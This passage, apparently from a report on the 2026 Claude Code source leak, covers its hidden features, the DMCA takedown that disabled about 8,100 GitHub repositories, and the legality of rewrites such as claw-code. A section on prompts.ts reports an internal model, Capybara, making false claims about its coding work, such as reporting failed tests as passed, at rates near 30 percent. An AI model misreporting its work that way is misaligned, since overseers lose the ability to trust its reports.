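4. It shortens the main index to under 200 lines and about 25 kilobytes.

It can run shell commands that read the project but not commands that change it. The instructions call the process a dream, "a reflective pass over your memory files".

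VentureBeat and *Inside Claude Code* treat autoDream as part of KAIROS, but it has its own folder and its own switch. Sawers (2026) had already described it in *Anthropic tests ‘auto dream’ to clean up Claude Code's memory* on 26 March, five days before the leak. According to a bug report listed in *Claude Code Memory 2.0*, some users could see a setting for it, but the command `/dream` gave them only the error "Unknown skill".

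**Ultraplan** plans difficult tasks in the cloud. In the leaked version, Claude Opus 4.6 has up to 30 minutes to write a plan, while the user's machine checks every three seconds whether it is ready. The user reads the plan in a browser and can send it back for changes. After approving it, the user chooses whether to carry it out locally or let the cloud session write the code and open a pull request. The files included the time limit, the stages and the on-screen text, which suggests that Ultraplan was close to release.

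**Coordinator mode** puts one Claude in charge of several others. Workers investigate the project in parallel, the coordinator reads their reports and writes instructions, and workers then make the changes and test them. A system prompt of about 258 lines handles most of the management, while ordinary code starts the workers and delivers their messages. gu-log's *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026) notes that the prompt also covers when to reuse a worker and what to do if one crashes.

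One rule forbids the coordinator from writing "based on your findings" in its instructions to workers. Otherwise, it could tell a worker to "fix the login bug based on your findings" without understanding the bug. The coordinator must read the report and specify the change, such as which line of `auth.ts` is wrong and what should replace it.

**Buddy** is a small animal drawn in text characters next to where the user types. It has scores for qualities such as patience and snark, and Claude writes its personality. The program works out the species from the user's ID, so the same user always gets the same pet. There are 18 species, in classes from common (60 percent of users) to legendary (1 percent). One pet in 100 is also "shiny", so one in 10,000 is both shiny and legendary. Buddy was finished and had a publicity plan, with a teaser from 1 to 7 April and a full launch in May.

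### Model codenames and the false-claims note

Anthropic gives its models animal codenames. VentureBeat identifies Fennec as Opus 4.6 and Numbat as an unreleased model still in testing. Little else is known about Numbat, and nobody has convincingly matched it to a later product.

Readers disagreed about what Capybara was. VentureBeat called it a variant of Claude 4.6, and *Claude Code Source Leak* guessed that it was Sonnet 4.6. Kuberwastaken thought it was a new family of models, with a fast version that could handle a million tokens. A new family is the most likely reading, because Anthropic's leaked draft post used the name for a new tier above Opus, which became Claude Mythos Preview.

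A developer's comment in the file `prompts.ts` gives a false-claims rate of 29-30 percent for Capybara version 8, compared with 16.7 percent for version 4. The comment introduces extra instructions, at first only for staff, that tell the model not to report failed tests as passed and not to hedge results it has confirmed. Anthropic planned to test the instructions on some customers before giving them to everyone.

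The comment does not define a false claim or name the test, so its percentages are hard to interpret. If a model writes ten reports of ten statements each, and three of the reports contain one false statement, the rate is 30 percent of reports but 3 percent of statements. *Inside Claude Code* says that the model makes false or exaggerated claims about 30 percent of the time, which goes further than the comment. The extra instructions suggest that Anthropic was measuring how honestly the model reported on its own coding work, perhaps on tasks chosen for their difficulty.

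The comparison between versions is more informative, if Anthropic gave both the same test. The rate of false claims had risen by roughly three quarters, and Anthropic thought this serious enough to change the prompt. But both were internal versions, so the figures do not measure how often the released model made false claims.

Capybara also sometimes stopped writing too early after a tool result. The developers worked around this by changing how the harness arranged the text it sent, for instance by adding the words "Tool loaded." Kuberwastaken found that the developers could switch these workarounds off remotely.

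The code also mentioned Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.8. Opus 4.7 came out two weeks later, but the next Sonnet model was Sonnet 5, released at the end of June. Both version numbers appear in the instructions for undercover mode as examples of what Claude must not reveal, so they may have been chosen only because they were plausible.

### What Anthropic released

Anthropic (2026) publishes weekly summaries of the main changes to Claude Code. Together with its other announcements, they give this record up to December 2026:

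| Feature | State of the leaked code | What Anthropic released | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | Partial | Scheduled "routines" (April), Claude Tag (June), Claude Duet (October) | Several products share its functions |
| autoDream | Apparently complete | "Dreaming" for agents that developers build (May) | Developers can review changes to the memory |
| ULTRAPLAN | Apparently complete | Ultraplan preview (April), since removed | Very close to the leaked version |
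| Coordinator mode | Apparently complete | "Dynamic workflows" (May) | Claude writes a script that directs the subagents |
| Buddy | Apparently complete | `/buddy` (April), removed within about ten days | No full launch in May |

Anthropic released Ultraplan in the week of 6 April. As in the leaked code, it drafted a plan in the cloud, and the user reviewed the plan in the browser and chose where to carry it out (Anthropic, 2026). Users could also comment on individual sections of a plan. According to The Decoder, they needed a GitHub repository and at least version 2.1.91 of Claude Code, which had come out two days after the leak.

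Anthropic's undated notice *Ultraplan is no longer available* says only that the company may change or remove research previews based on feedback. It recommends planning locally or starting an ordinary cloud session instead, so users can still do most of what Ultraplan did with a little more work.

Buddy appeared on schedule at the start of April. Claude Buddy Checker's *How to Keep Your Claude Buddy Forever* (2026), a guide on a fan site, reports that it arrived in version 2.1.89 and was removed in version 2.1.97. By 10 April, users who typed `/buddy` got an error. According to the site, Anthropic called Buddy an April Fools' feature and closed requests to bring it back, marking them "not planned". The dates in the code suggest that the company once intended to keep it longer.

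KAIROS is harder to trace because Anthropic released several of its functions separately. In the same week as Ultraplan, Claude Code got a tool that watches for events in the background. Its `/loop` command, which repeats a task, began letting Claude decide when the next run, or "tick", should come. Phone notifications followed a week later, along with routines, which start a cloud agent at a set time or when something happens on GitHub. In each case, the user sets up a particular job, whereas KAIROS would have looked for things to do by itself.

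Two later products come closer to that. In June, Constantin's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate* (2026) reported that Claude Tag follows conversations in the workplace chat program Slack and flags updates unasked. Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October. *Claude Duet* (Anthropic, 2026) says the product keeps working while the user is away and waits for approval "when it matters". But it is a personal assistant for email, calendars and errands. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* reported that only paying subscribers could get it, through a waiting list.

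These products may draw on KAIROS, but their similarity to it is weak evidence of that. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers published in November, explains that such an agent spends most of its time asleep and needs five parts: a queue of incoming events, timers, memory, permissions and a way to deliver its work. KAIROS had rough equivalents of most of these, but almost any always-on agent would too.

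Part of autoDream's name survived. Miller (2026), in *Anthropic Launches New Claude Agent Features for Enhanced AI Performance*, reported on 6 May that agents built on Anthropic's platform could now use "dreaming" to organise their memories and find repeated mistakes. Developers can let the updates happen automatically or check them first. The weekly summaries up to September do not announce autoDream for Claude Code, though some users may have had it. In June, Anthropic gave Claude Code a simpler remedy, which reminds Claude to shorten its memory index when the index nears its size limit.

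Coordinator mode did not appear under that name either. Dynamic workflows, released in late May, can direct dozens or hundreds of subagents. In coordinator mode, the lead model would have decided what to do next after each subagent's report, while in a workflow Claude writes a script that organises the work. In June, Anthropic also let subagents start their own subagents, and in August it let separate sessions message each other.

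The leaked code was therefore a good guide to what Anthropic would release in the next few weeks. Buddy and Ultraplan came out within two weeks of the leak, as did a preview of computer use in the terminal, which *Anatomy of the Claude Code Leak* had listed among the hidden features. The code was a much poorer guide to which features would last, since Anthropic later dropped Ultraplan.

The code showed the general direction of development for the rest of the year, towards agents that work longer, remember more and divide up their tasks. This was useful to know but not very surprising, since Claude Code already had memory files and subagents, and other developers were also building always-on agents.

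### Conway

Some reports say the leak also exposed Conway, a platform for always-on agents. One is *Anthropic's Claude Source Code Leak Reveals Ambitious AI Agent Capabilities*, an AI-generated summary of press articles in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

Conway, an always-on agent, became public through a separate report rather than the leaked code. That report, TestingCatalog's *Anthropic tests its own always-on "Conway" agent*, describes an unreleased option in the sidebar of Claude's own interface and does not mention the npm package. The leaked package did not contain the claude.ai website, and *Anatomy of the Claude Code Leak* does not list Conway among the gated features. TechBriefly (2026) dates TestingCatalog's report to 1 April, one day after the leak, which makes it easy to see why Conway was mistaken for part of it.

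The two projects also sounded similar. Conway would give each user a separate Claude environment that other services could wake by calling a web address. It could run Claude Code, use the Chrome browser and send notifications. Three weeks later, TestingCatalog's *Anthropics works on its always-on agent with new UI extensions* (2026) reported that settings for Conway had also appeared in updates to Claude's iPhone app.

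Anthropic's website did not list a product called Conway in November 2026. Duet, released six months after those reports, also runs in the background and connects to outside services. Conway may have been an early version of Duet, but Anthropic has not confirmed a connection.

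## 31 March to 1 April: the takedown notices on GitHub

Anthropic removed version 2.1.88 from npm, where the list of versions now jumps from 2.1.87 to 2.1.89, but copies remained on GitHub. To remove those, the company used a takedown notice, as it had in March 2025. The notice named one repository, `nirholas/claude-code`, and nearly 100 forks. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories, including many whose owners had never posted leaked code, and Anthropic soon had to ask GitHub to restore most of them.

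### How a takedown notice works

Takedown notices come from section 512 of US copyright law, which the DMCA added in 1998. The section protects websites that host other people's material from damages they could otherwise owe when users infringe a copyright. The law, as published in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 5*, allows a court to award up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. To qualify for this protection, which lawyers call a safe harbour, a host must meet certain conditions, including quickly removing material after receiving a proper notice.

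The sender of a notice must do the following:

- identify the copyrighted work
- identify the material to remove, precisely enough for the host to find it
- sign the notice and give contact details
- state a good-faith belief that neither the copyright owner nor the law permits the use
- state that the information in the notice is accurate
- swear, under penalty of perjury, that they may act for the copyright owner

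The sender doesn't have to supply evidence, go to court or register the copyright first. The law applies the penalty of perjury only to the last item, but the GitHub form that Anthropic (2025) filled in a year earlier requires the sender to swear that the whole notice is accurate.

The U.S. Copyright Office explains in its public guide, *Section 512 of Title 17*, that hosts are never obliged to comply with a notice. But a host can lose its legal protection if it ignores a valid notice, and it isn't liable to the user for removing lawful material in good faith, as long as it follows the rules for objections. A host is therefore much safer complying first and letting the parties argue afterwards. The law professor Lydia Loren (2011) pointed out that this encourages hosts to comply automatically, which helps copyright owners who want to silence critics or claim more protection than the law gives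 them.

GitHub says in its takedown policy that it checks little beyond whether a notice meets the minimum requirements. It compares the process to "passing notes in class" and doesn't try to judge who is right.

A user can contest a removal by sending the host a counter-notice. The user must give a name, address and telephone number, accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court, and swear under penalty of perjury to a good-faith belief that the host removed the material by mistake or misidentified it. The host forwards the counter-notice to the sender of the takedown notice and must restore the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving it, unless the sender files a lawsuit first. If GitHub had received a counter-notice on Wednesday 1 April 2026, it would have had to restore the repository between 15 and 21 April, although a takedown can remove a repository within a day.

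Under Section 512(f), anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing must pay the damages that the removal causes, including legal costs. The same penalty applies to a user who lies in a counter-notice. The word "knowingly" makes the rule hard to use, because a careless sender who sincerely believes the claim has not broken it. Many victims would also have little to recover. A programmer whose hobby project disappears for a day, for example, probably hasn't lost any money.

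### GitHub's rule for forks

When GitHub disables a repository, it does not automatically disable the forks, because they belong to other users who may have changed them or may have a right to use the code. This has been the policy since GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* (2014). Before that, when GitHub disabled one repository, it disabled the whole network of forks. Copyright owners now have to investigate the forks and list the ones they want removed.

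GitHub makes two exceptions. If users are still forking a repository and the sender has listed every existing fork, GitHub also disables any forks that appear before it processes the notice. For a network of more than 100 repositories, GitHub may disable the entire network if the sender swears that they have reviewed a representative sample and believe that most or all of the forks infringe as much as the parent does.

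The second exception is sensible because if a leaked program gains 50 forks an hour, any list of them will be out of date before a lawyer can sign it. But it also lets a sender get thousands of repositories removed after looking at a handful. GitHub says only that it "may consider" allowing this, so it can refuse.

GitHub normally gives the owner of a repository about one business day to delete the disputed files, because it can't block individual files. If the sender of the notice says that the entire repository infringes, GitHub skips this step and disables it. Together, these rules mean that the owner of an unlisted fork can lose it without warning because the sender made a general statement about the network.

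### How GitHub came to disable 8,100 repositories

Anthropic's notice met GitHub's conditions for disabling a large network without warning. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 1 April that the company's lawyer stated that all of `nirholas/claude-code` infringed and that most of the forks infringed to the same extent. Because the network exceeded the 100-repository threshold, GitHub disabled all of its more than 8,100 repositories.

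GitHub publishes the takedown notices it processes, whether or not it agrees with the sender, and adds the number of repositories when it disables a whole network of forks. Outsiders could therefore see that Anthropic had named fewer than 100 forks and that GitHub had disabled more than eighty times as many repositories.

Developers then began to report that they had lost forks of `anthropics/claude-code`, Anthropic's own public repository. That repository doesn't contain Claude Code's source code. Anthropic uses it to collect bug reports and contributions, and one developer said a fork of it held only skills, examples and documentation.

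These forks could be in the same network as the leaked code because GitHub defines a network by descent and takes no account of what the repositories contain. Suppose this happens:

1. Anthropic publishes `anthropics/claude-code`.
2. Ana forks it to correct a mistake in the documentation.
3. After the leak, Ben forks it as well and uploads the leaked source files to his fork.
4. Carla forks Ben's repository to get the leaked files.

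All four repositories now belong to one network. If GitHub disables the network because of what Ben uploaded, Ana loses her fork too, even though she never had the leaked files.

`nirholas/claude-code` was almost certainly in Ben's position. This is an inference from the fact that people who had forked only the public repository lost their forks when GitHub disabled the network of `nirholas/claude-code`. It is hard to see how that could have happened if the two networks had been separate.

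The exception for large networks depends on a representative sample, and whoever prepared the notice can't have taken one from the network that GitHub disabled. Even if half of the 8,100 repositories had contained leaked code, a random check of ten would have found at least one clean fork 99.9 percent of the time. The reviewer probably looked at copies made from `nirholas/claude-code`, found the leaked files in all of them, and did not realise that GitHub's "network" also included everything descended from Anthropic's own repository.

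GitHub shares some of the responsibility. It knows which repository every fork comes from, so it could have noticed that the network started from a repository owned by the company making the complaint. Its policy is not to investigate forks, but that is a weak excuse for disabling thousands of repositories that the sender hasn't listed. Disabling only the forks descended from the repository in the notice would still have taken down Carla's repository in the example, but not Ana's.

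The Innovation Attorney's *The Claude Source Code Leak* adds that the takedown disabled "portions of Anthropic's own public repository". This is unlikely to be literally true, since GitHub can only disable whole repositories. The phrase probably refers to the forks.

### Objections and the retraction

The takedowns affected the developer Theo Browne, whose fork contained no leaked source code. Browne had used it only to propose an edit to a skill, a set of instructions for Claude. Another developer, Danila Poyarkov, received a takedown just for forking the public repository. Someone replying to these complaints compared the experience to "getting a parking ticket for using a public sidewalk".

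Robert McLaws, another developer, was angrier. According to the newsletter Natural20, he told Anthropic that "your lawyers don't know how to read a repo" and announced a counter-notice.

Gergely Orosz, who writes the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, called the takedowns an abuse of the DMCA. Orosz said it is "neither OK, nor legal" to send a notice about something that infringes no copyright. It is easy to agree that the takedowns were not OK, whether or not they were legal, because Anthropic had invited people to work with its public repository and some who did lost their work as a result.

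It is less clear whether the notice was illegal. Under section 512(f), someone would have to show that Anthropic knew its statement about the forks was false. The company had no obvious reason to want its own contributors' forks removed, and the mistake was embarrassing. The statement was also one of belief ("I believe that all or most..."), so proving it false would mean proving that the person who signed it didn't believe it. A court might judge the signer harshly for swearing to have reviewed a representative sample of the forks without having done so, but carelessness alone does not violate section 512(f) as written.

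Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied to the complaints on X. "This was not intentional, we've been working with GitHub to fix it," he wrote, and said things "should be better now". PiunikaWeb had added the reply to its article by 2 April.

Anthropic also sent GitHub a formal retraction. According to Natural20, it asked GitHub to reinstate every repository that the original notice had not explicitly listed. Ratner writes in *Anthropic's Spectacular Hypocrisy on Code, Copyright, and the Public Domain* that this left one repository and 96 forks covered by the notice. Those 97 repositories were about 1.2 percent of the number GitHub had disabled. The essay is very hostile to Anthropic, but its count agrees with Natural20's.

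The retraction was much better for the developers than the legal remedy, which would have required each of them to write a counter-notice, hand over a home address and wait until the middle of April. They got it because the mistake was public, affected thousands of people and embarrassed a well-known company. A single developer who lost a fork to a similar mistake would have had much less influence.

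Some critics objected to the takedown system itself. On 2 April, Pluralistic (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow's blog, called takedown notices a kind of "copyright-based censorship demand" that gets material removed without evidence or a judge's order. The German technology site heise online similarly complained that platforms have to remove material immediately, without court review.

This is a fair description of the law. A judge who saw the list of 8,100 repositories would probably have asked what was in them. But an owner of leaked code also has a good case for fast removal, because more people can download a copy the longer it stays up. Requiring a court order for each copy would have protected Browne's fork but made the law nearly useless against the leak. The mistake came from GitHub's exception for large networks, which GitHub wrote and could change without Congress.

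### The figure of 8,000 leaked copies

Many accounts still say that Anthropic removed more than 8,000 copies of the leaked code, a figure that comes from early news reports. The Wall Street Journal wrote that a copyright request had removed more than "8,000 copies and adaptations of the raw Claude Code instructions", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*. The discussion site Slashdot repeated the figure in *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026), where readers were commenting by 1:03 pm on 1 April.

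The claim was reasonable when it was written, because GitHub had disabled more than 8,000 repositories and Anthropic had sworn that most of them infringed. It lost that basis when Anthropic retracted its statement about the roughly 8,000 repositories it hadn't listed.

Nobody has published a count of how many of the 8,100 repositories contained the leaked code. The 97 that Anthropic continued to claim are a sensible minimum, assuming it had checked its list. The true number may well be higher, since some people could have forked `nirholas/claude-code` after Anthropic drew up the list, and the retraction would have restored their copies along with the forks that didn't contain the leaked code. As a count of leaked copies, the 8,100 figure wrongly includes those unrelated forks and omits copies in other networks. The Innovation Attorney's statement that people had mirrored the code "across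 more than 8,100 GitHub repositories" is no better supported.

A second mistake is to say that Anthropic sent thousands of notices, when a single notice was enough for GitHub to disable the whole network. GigaLaw's *Anthropic Sends Thousands of Takedown Notices for Claude Code* makes this mistake in its title, as does Jenkins (2026) in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, a post for the copyright blog IPKat. The mistake also appears in heise online, which cites IPKat for "over 8100" requests. The confusion is understandable, because GitHub forwards a notice to each user it affects, and thousands of people who opened such an email on the same morning would naturally think that Anthropic had sent thousands of notices.

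Jenkins's post, with 8,100 notices in the headline, is dated 30 April, four weeks after Cherny had admitted the mistake. More careful accounts were available by then. In April the law firm Venable, citing PCWorld, wrote in *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026) that the takedown was broad at first and later narrowed. Even heise online, which repeats the larger number, mentions further down that Anthropic quickly reduced its claims to just under a hundred copies.

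### Copies that stayed available

The takedown had some effect. PiunikaWeb reported at the start of April that the leaked files had become harder to find, and a casual reader who searched GitHub for `nirholas/claude-code` would no longer have found the code.

Anyone more determined to get the code still had several options. A notice to GitHub covers only GitHub, and the Copyright Office warns copyright owners that they must send another notice if somebody posts another copy. A host outside the United States may ignore a notice because it does not fear US law. Copies had also reached decentralised platforms, according to The Innovation Attorney. These spread files over many users' computers, so there may be no company that can receive a notice and delete everything. Notices also could not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

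Programmers had meanwhile begun to publish versions rewritten in other languages, which raised a different legal question from exact copies. The original source also remained in use. Liu and colleagues published their study of it two weeks after the takedown, and Barbaste and colleagues could still work from it in July.

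## April 2026: rewrites of the leaked code in other languages

The best-known rewrite, claw-code, appeared on GitHub within hours of the leak. Sigrid Jin, one of Claude Code's heaviest users, had OpenAI's Codex rebuild the core of the program in Python. Jin called it a clean-room rewrite, which normally means one written by people who have not seen the original code. The term doesn't fit, because Jin had studied the leaked files and Codex worked from them, but that doesn't settle whether claw-code infringes Anthropic's copyright.

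### How Jin made claw-code

According to Jin's account in the project's readme, *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (instructkr, 2026), Jin woke at 4 am on 31 March to a phone full of messages about the leak. Jin's girlfriend in Korea was worried that Anthropic might take legal action over the code on Jin's computer, so Jin "ported the core features to Python from scratch" and published them before sunrise. The readme gives no time zone, but the US West Coast fits best, because 4 am there was about two and a half hours after Chaofan Shou's post, while 4 am in New York or Seoul was before it.

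Jin ran Codex through oh-my-codex, a program by Yeachan Heo that coordinates several agents. One mode had agents review the code in parallel, and another kept them working and checking in a loop. Jin also knew the original product well. Ten days earlier, The Wall Street Journal had reported that Jin used 25 billion Claude Code tokens in a year.

The first version did much less than many reports suggested. As instructkr described it, the port mostly listed the original's parts. The files for commands and tools recorded what remained to be ported, and `query_engine.py` printed a progress summary. None of the commands in the quick-start guide started a coding agent. *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dykema, says instead that the developer translated "the entire codebase".

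Natural20 reports that a version in Rust, a language that produces faster programs, had its first release the same day. According to There's AI For That's *Claw Code*, oh-my-codex handled the overall design, and a similar tool called oh-my-opencode helped with later coding and checks. Jenkins noted that Elon Musk's company xAI contributed credit for its Grok models, which Jin said "greatly helped".

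Other developers made smaller rewrites. Live in the Future's *We Read 512,000 Lines of Anthropic's Leaked Code* describes ClawC, a C++ version by Om Tripathi that had 10 stars at the time, and Cathedral AI's copy of the autoDream memory feature. Cathedral kept the three conditions for starting a run and the four cleanup steps, but built them on its own system. The Innovation Attorney also counts OpenCode as a response to the leak, but this is wrong because OpenCode's repository dates from April 2025, eleven months earlier.

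### The "fastest-growing repository" claim

GitHub users can bookmark a repository by giving it a star. According to Jin's readme, the project received 50,000 stars in two hours, while Natural20 reported 100,000 in under 24 hours. Claw Times (2026) noted that the project's press release gave a third figure, 72,000, in the same week, though the numbers may come from different days.

Star History (2026), a site that tracks star counts, reports that the most stars any repository has gained in one day is 74,578, by DeepSeek Harness, another agent program, on 13 August 2026. So claw-code cannot have gained 100,000 on a single calendar date, but it could have done so in 24 hours spread over two dates. ghtrends' *Treat the README warning as the product boundary* (2026) gives it about 39,900 stars on 31 March, so it would have needed about 60,100 more the next day.

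Claw-code was probably the fastest project to reach 100,000 GitHub stars at the time, but a broader claim is hard to defend. DeepSeek Harness also passed 100,000 on its second day and had 200,000 within 15 days. Star History's *ultraworkers/claw-code* (2026) shows 191,900 stars for claw-code on 19 May and only 89 new ones that week. In September, it was still missing from the site's list of software projects with 200,000 stars. In *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), GitHub calls OpenClaw, a personal assistant with about 388,000 stars, the fastest-growing project.

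GitHub stars measure attention, not whether anyone runs a program or whether it works. People can also buy them. *Inside GitHub's Fake Star Economy* (Saxena, 2026) cites a Carnegie Mellon study that found six million fake stars on the site. There is no evidence that anyone bought stars for claw-code, and the leak was famous enough to explain the interest. The project had 109,900 forks, more than one for every two stars, while OpenClaw had about one for every five. Some people may have forked claw-code to keep a copy in case Anthropic got it removed.

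By June the readme described claw-code as closer to a public exhibit than a product. For real work it recommended two related tools, which had 889 and 511 stars, according to ghtrends, while claw-code had 193,624. claw-code was still under active development, with a broad set of features and recent security fixes. In July the organisation that runs it, Ultraworkers, described it as "an agent-managed museum exhibit" that AI agents maintained without human help. About 96 percent of the code was now Rust, leaving little of the Python that had made the project famous.

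### Ideas, expression and translation

US copyright law protects the expression in a program, meaning the particular way it is written, but not the ideas and methods behind it. Anyone may write an agent that runs safe tool calls together, even if they got the idea from Claude Code.

But a copyright owner also controls derivative works, which are new works based on an existing one, such as a French translation of an English novel. Dykema explains that translating a program into another programming language can also create a derivative work if the translation carries over protected expression. The translator then owns only what they added. claw-code's open-source licence could not give users permission to copy anything that belonged to Anthropic.

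To decide what a second program has taken, many US courts use a test from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a 1992 appeals court decision. It has three steps:

1. **Abstraction:** describe the first program at several levels, from its general purpose down to individual lines.
2. **Filtration:** at each level, set aside whatever copyright doesn't protect. This includes ideas, standard techniques, and anything that efficiency or compatibility requires.
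3. **Comparison:** look for what remains in the second program.

Suppose the leaked code had contained this function, which is invented. It divides tool calls into groups that can run together:

```
// Polite tools share a bus; rude ones ride alone.
function fillBuses(calls: Call[]): Call[][] {
  const buses: Call[][] = [];
  for (const call of calls) {
    const bus = buses[buses.length - 1];
    if (bus && call.polite && bus[0].polite && bus.length < 10)
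      bus.push(call);
    else buses.push([call]);
  }
  return buses;
}
```

Here is a line-by-line translation into Python:

```
# Polite tools share a bus; rude ones ride alone.
def fill_buses(calls):
    buses = []
    for call in calls:
        bus = buses[-1] if buses else None
        if bus and call.polite and bus[0].polite and len(bus) < 10:
            bus.append(call)
        else:
            buses.append([call])
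    return buses
```

Now suppose another programmer never sees either version and gets only this description: "Keep the calls in order. Group neighbouring safe calls, at most ten to a group. Give every other call its own group." They might write:

```
from itertools import groupby

def make_batches(calls):
    batches = []
    for safe, run in groupby(calls, key=lambda c: c.safe):
        run = list(run)
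        size = 10 if safe else 1
        for i in range(0, len(run), size):
            batches.append(run[i:i + size])
    return batches
```

All three produce the same groups. Given two reads, a search, an edit and another read, each puts the first three calls together and leaves the last two on their own.

A court would set aside the grouping rule because it is a method. It would probably also set aside the limit of ten and the ordinary loop through a list. That might leave the comment, the joke about buses, the names that follow from it, and perhaps the exact arrangement of the code. The translation has all of these, while the independent version has none. A function this small might contain too little expression to matter, but a program of 512,000 lines reflects many more choices, including how to divide it into parts.

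Live in the Future wrote of claw-code that "The DMCA cannot touch it", arguing that a Python version of a TypeScript program is legally a different work. It did not compare the rewrite with the original to see whether protected expression had been copied. Dykema concludes that Anthropic could send a takedown notice against a rewrite that copied protected expression, although the case would be harder than one about exact copies. A notice might well have worked in practice, since hosts usually comply.

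The evidence on what claw-code copied is mixed. instructkr wrote that the port mirrored the names of the original's main files and subsystems, along with its lists of commands and tools. Many of these are short, functional labels that a court would probably not protect, but it might protect the way they fit together. The project also says that independent audits found no Anthropic source code in it. That doesn't rule out copying, because the Python translation above contains no TypeScript either. Jenkins thought claw-code was likely a derivative work but that the question remained "legally untested" without a direct comparison of the two programs.

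According to Jin's readme, the leaked snapshot was "no longer part of the tracked repository state", so the repository had once contained it. A file deleted in Git normally stays in the project's history, where others can retrieve it, unless the owner also rewrites the history.

Even if claw-code had copied protected expression, Jin could argue fair use. US courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much was taken, and the effect on the original's market. Dykema thinks this defence would probably fail for a close rewrite that competes with the original. Its argument relies partly on the code never having been "lawfully released to the public", which is weak because Anthropic released the code itself, though by accident.

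Earlier cases about compatibility offer only limited help. Jenkins notes that courts let companies copy code from Sega and Sony while working out how to make compatible products. But developers didn't need the leaked source to connect a program to Claude, because Anthropic publishes instructions for that.

### Whether an AI can do a clean-room rewrite

Copyright infringement requires copying, so a programmer who independently writes something similar has not infringed. Independence is hard to prove, but a clean-room rewrite provides evidence of it by separating the people who study the original from those who write the new program.

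The standard example of a clean-room rewrite is Compaq, which in 1982 wanted to build computers compatible with IBM's. One team studied the BIOS, the basic software that starts an IBM computer, and described what it did. A second team, which had never seen IBM's code, wrote a new BIOS from the description. Lawyers supervised the work, which took months.

Altai did something similar after learning that one of its programmers had copied about 30 percent of an Altai program from Computer Associates. It locked the copied code away and had eight other programmers write a replacement. Altai had to pay damages for the first version, but the court found that the replacement did not infringe.

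Jin's project lacked this separation. By Jin's account, oh-my-codex ran the whole process "from reading the original harness structure to producing a working Python tree". The readme included a command for comparing the port with a local copy of the leaked archive. Live in the Future argued that Jin was both teams and that the AI served as the "separation layer". But an AI that reads the original code and then writes the replacement doesn't separate the two tasks, just as a programmer who did both wouldn't.

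An AI could come closer to a real clean room with two separate sessions. The first would read the code and write a description like the one in the example. A person would remove any borrowed names or phrases, and the second session would write the program from the description alone. Complete logs from the harness could show what the second session had received, which would be better evidence than a programmer's assurance that they hadn't looked at the original code.

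The separation could still fail if the AI had trained on the leaked code, and Tech Jack Solutions (2026) asks whether the defence would apply in that case. The Codex model Jin used could not have trained on version 2.1.88, which had been public for only hours. Its training data might have included copies from the February 2025 leak, though, because those had been on GitHub for over a year. Later models might also have trained on the 2026 code. A developer who didn't know about such training could still be liable, because US law doesn't require intent for ordinary civil infringement.

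None of this proves that claw-code infringes. Someone who has read a program can still lawfully write another that uses only its ideas. But Jin has to rely on the differences between the two programs, without the extra evidence a clean room would have provided.

### Trade secret law

Trade secret law can protect methods that copyright doesn't. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, information qualifies as a trade secret only if it has economic value because competitors don't know it and can't easily find it out, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

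Reasonable measures don't have to be perfect. Companies typically limit who can see the information, protect it with passwords and have employees sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic could point out that it kept its source repositories private, distributed a minified bundle and removed unreleased features from the customer version. But it also put the source on a public registry for the second time in 14 months. The Innovation Attorney expects a court to treat the repetition as evidence of a lasting weakness in Anthropic's controls.

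Publication is a problem even if the earlier measures were reasonable, because information everyone can read is no longer secret. Courts generally hold that an owner who accidentally publishes a secret loses it. Anthropic's remaining secrets would be whatever didn't leak, such as the model weights, its server software and any parts of KAIROS missing from the source map.

The owner must also show misappropriation, which usually involves getting the information through theft, bribery, breach of confidence or other improper means. Downloading a public package from npm is none of these, and the Act expressly allows reverse engineering.

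Anthropic's best remaining argument is that the Act also covers secrets learned by accident. It can apply to someone who uses a secret when they know, or have reason to know, that it is a secret and that they learned it by mistake. The Act exempts people who materially changed their position before they found out, for example by investing in a product. If a supplier emails a secret formula to the wrong company, that company may not be free to build a business on it.

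The Innovation Attorney similarly sees commercial users who knew about the leak as Anthropic's most promising targets. Jin clearly knew, but the argument works only while the information is secret, and Jin started after Shou had made the leak public. A competitor that had quietly found the source map before Shou's post would be a better target.

Patents can protect a method after it becomes public, but under US law the inventor must apply within a year of the disclosure. Anthropic would have until the end of March 2027 to apply for patents on anything patentable that the leak first made public.

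As of December 2026, Anthropic is not known to have sued or sent a takedown notice over claw-code or any other rewrite, and no court is known to have ruled on one. Anthropic would have to register its copyright before suing for infringement, and it would face questions about how much of the code humans had written. The Innovation Attorney adds that if Anthropic didn't register within three months of publication, it could recover only its actual losses and the infringer's profits. Both would be hard to find in the case of claw-code, which is free and describes itself as a museum exhibit.

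## The first weeks: how developers, researchers and criminals responded

Only a few programmers tried to rewrite Claude Code. Many more read the leaked source, or read about it, and argued over how good it was and how much it would help Anthropic's rivals. Researchers began using it in studies. Criminals were quicker. About 13 hours after Chaofan Shou's post, they were offering malware disguised as the leaked code.

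### Views, stars and forks

Shou's post had tens of millions of views in less than a day, according to Tangermann's article *The Fact That Anthropic Has Been Boasting About How Much Its Development* on the news site Futurism. A reader who returned to the post could count more than once.

The GitHub figures vary much more. Aras's *Notes from Reading Claude Code's Leaked Source* reports that one copy received 60,000 stars within a few hours. *Inside Claude Code* reports more than 40,000 forks before Anthropic had the code removed. Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026), published on 3 April, reports that the security company Zscaler found over 84,000 stars and 82,000 forks.

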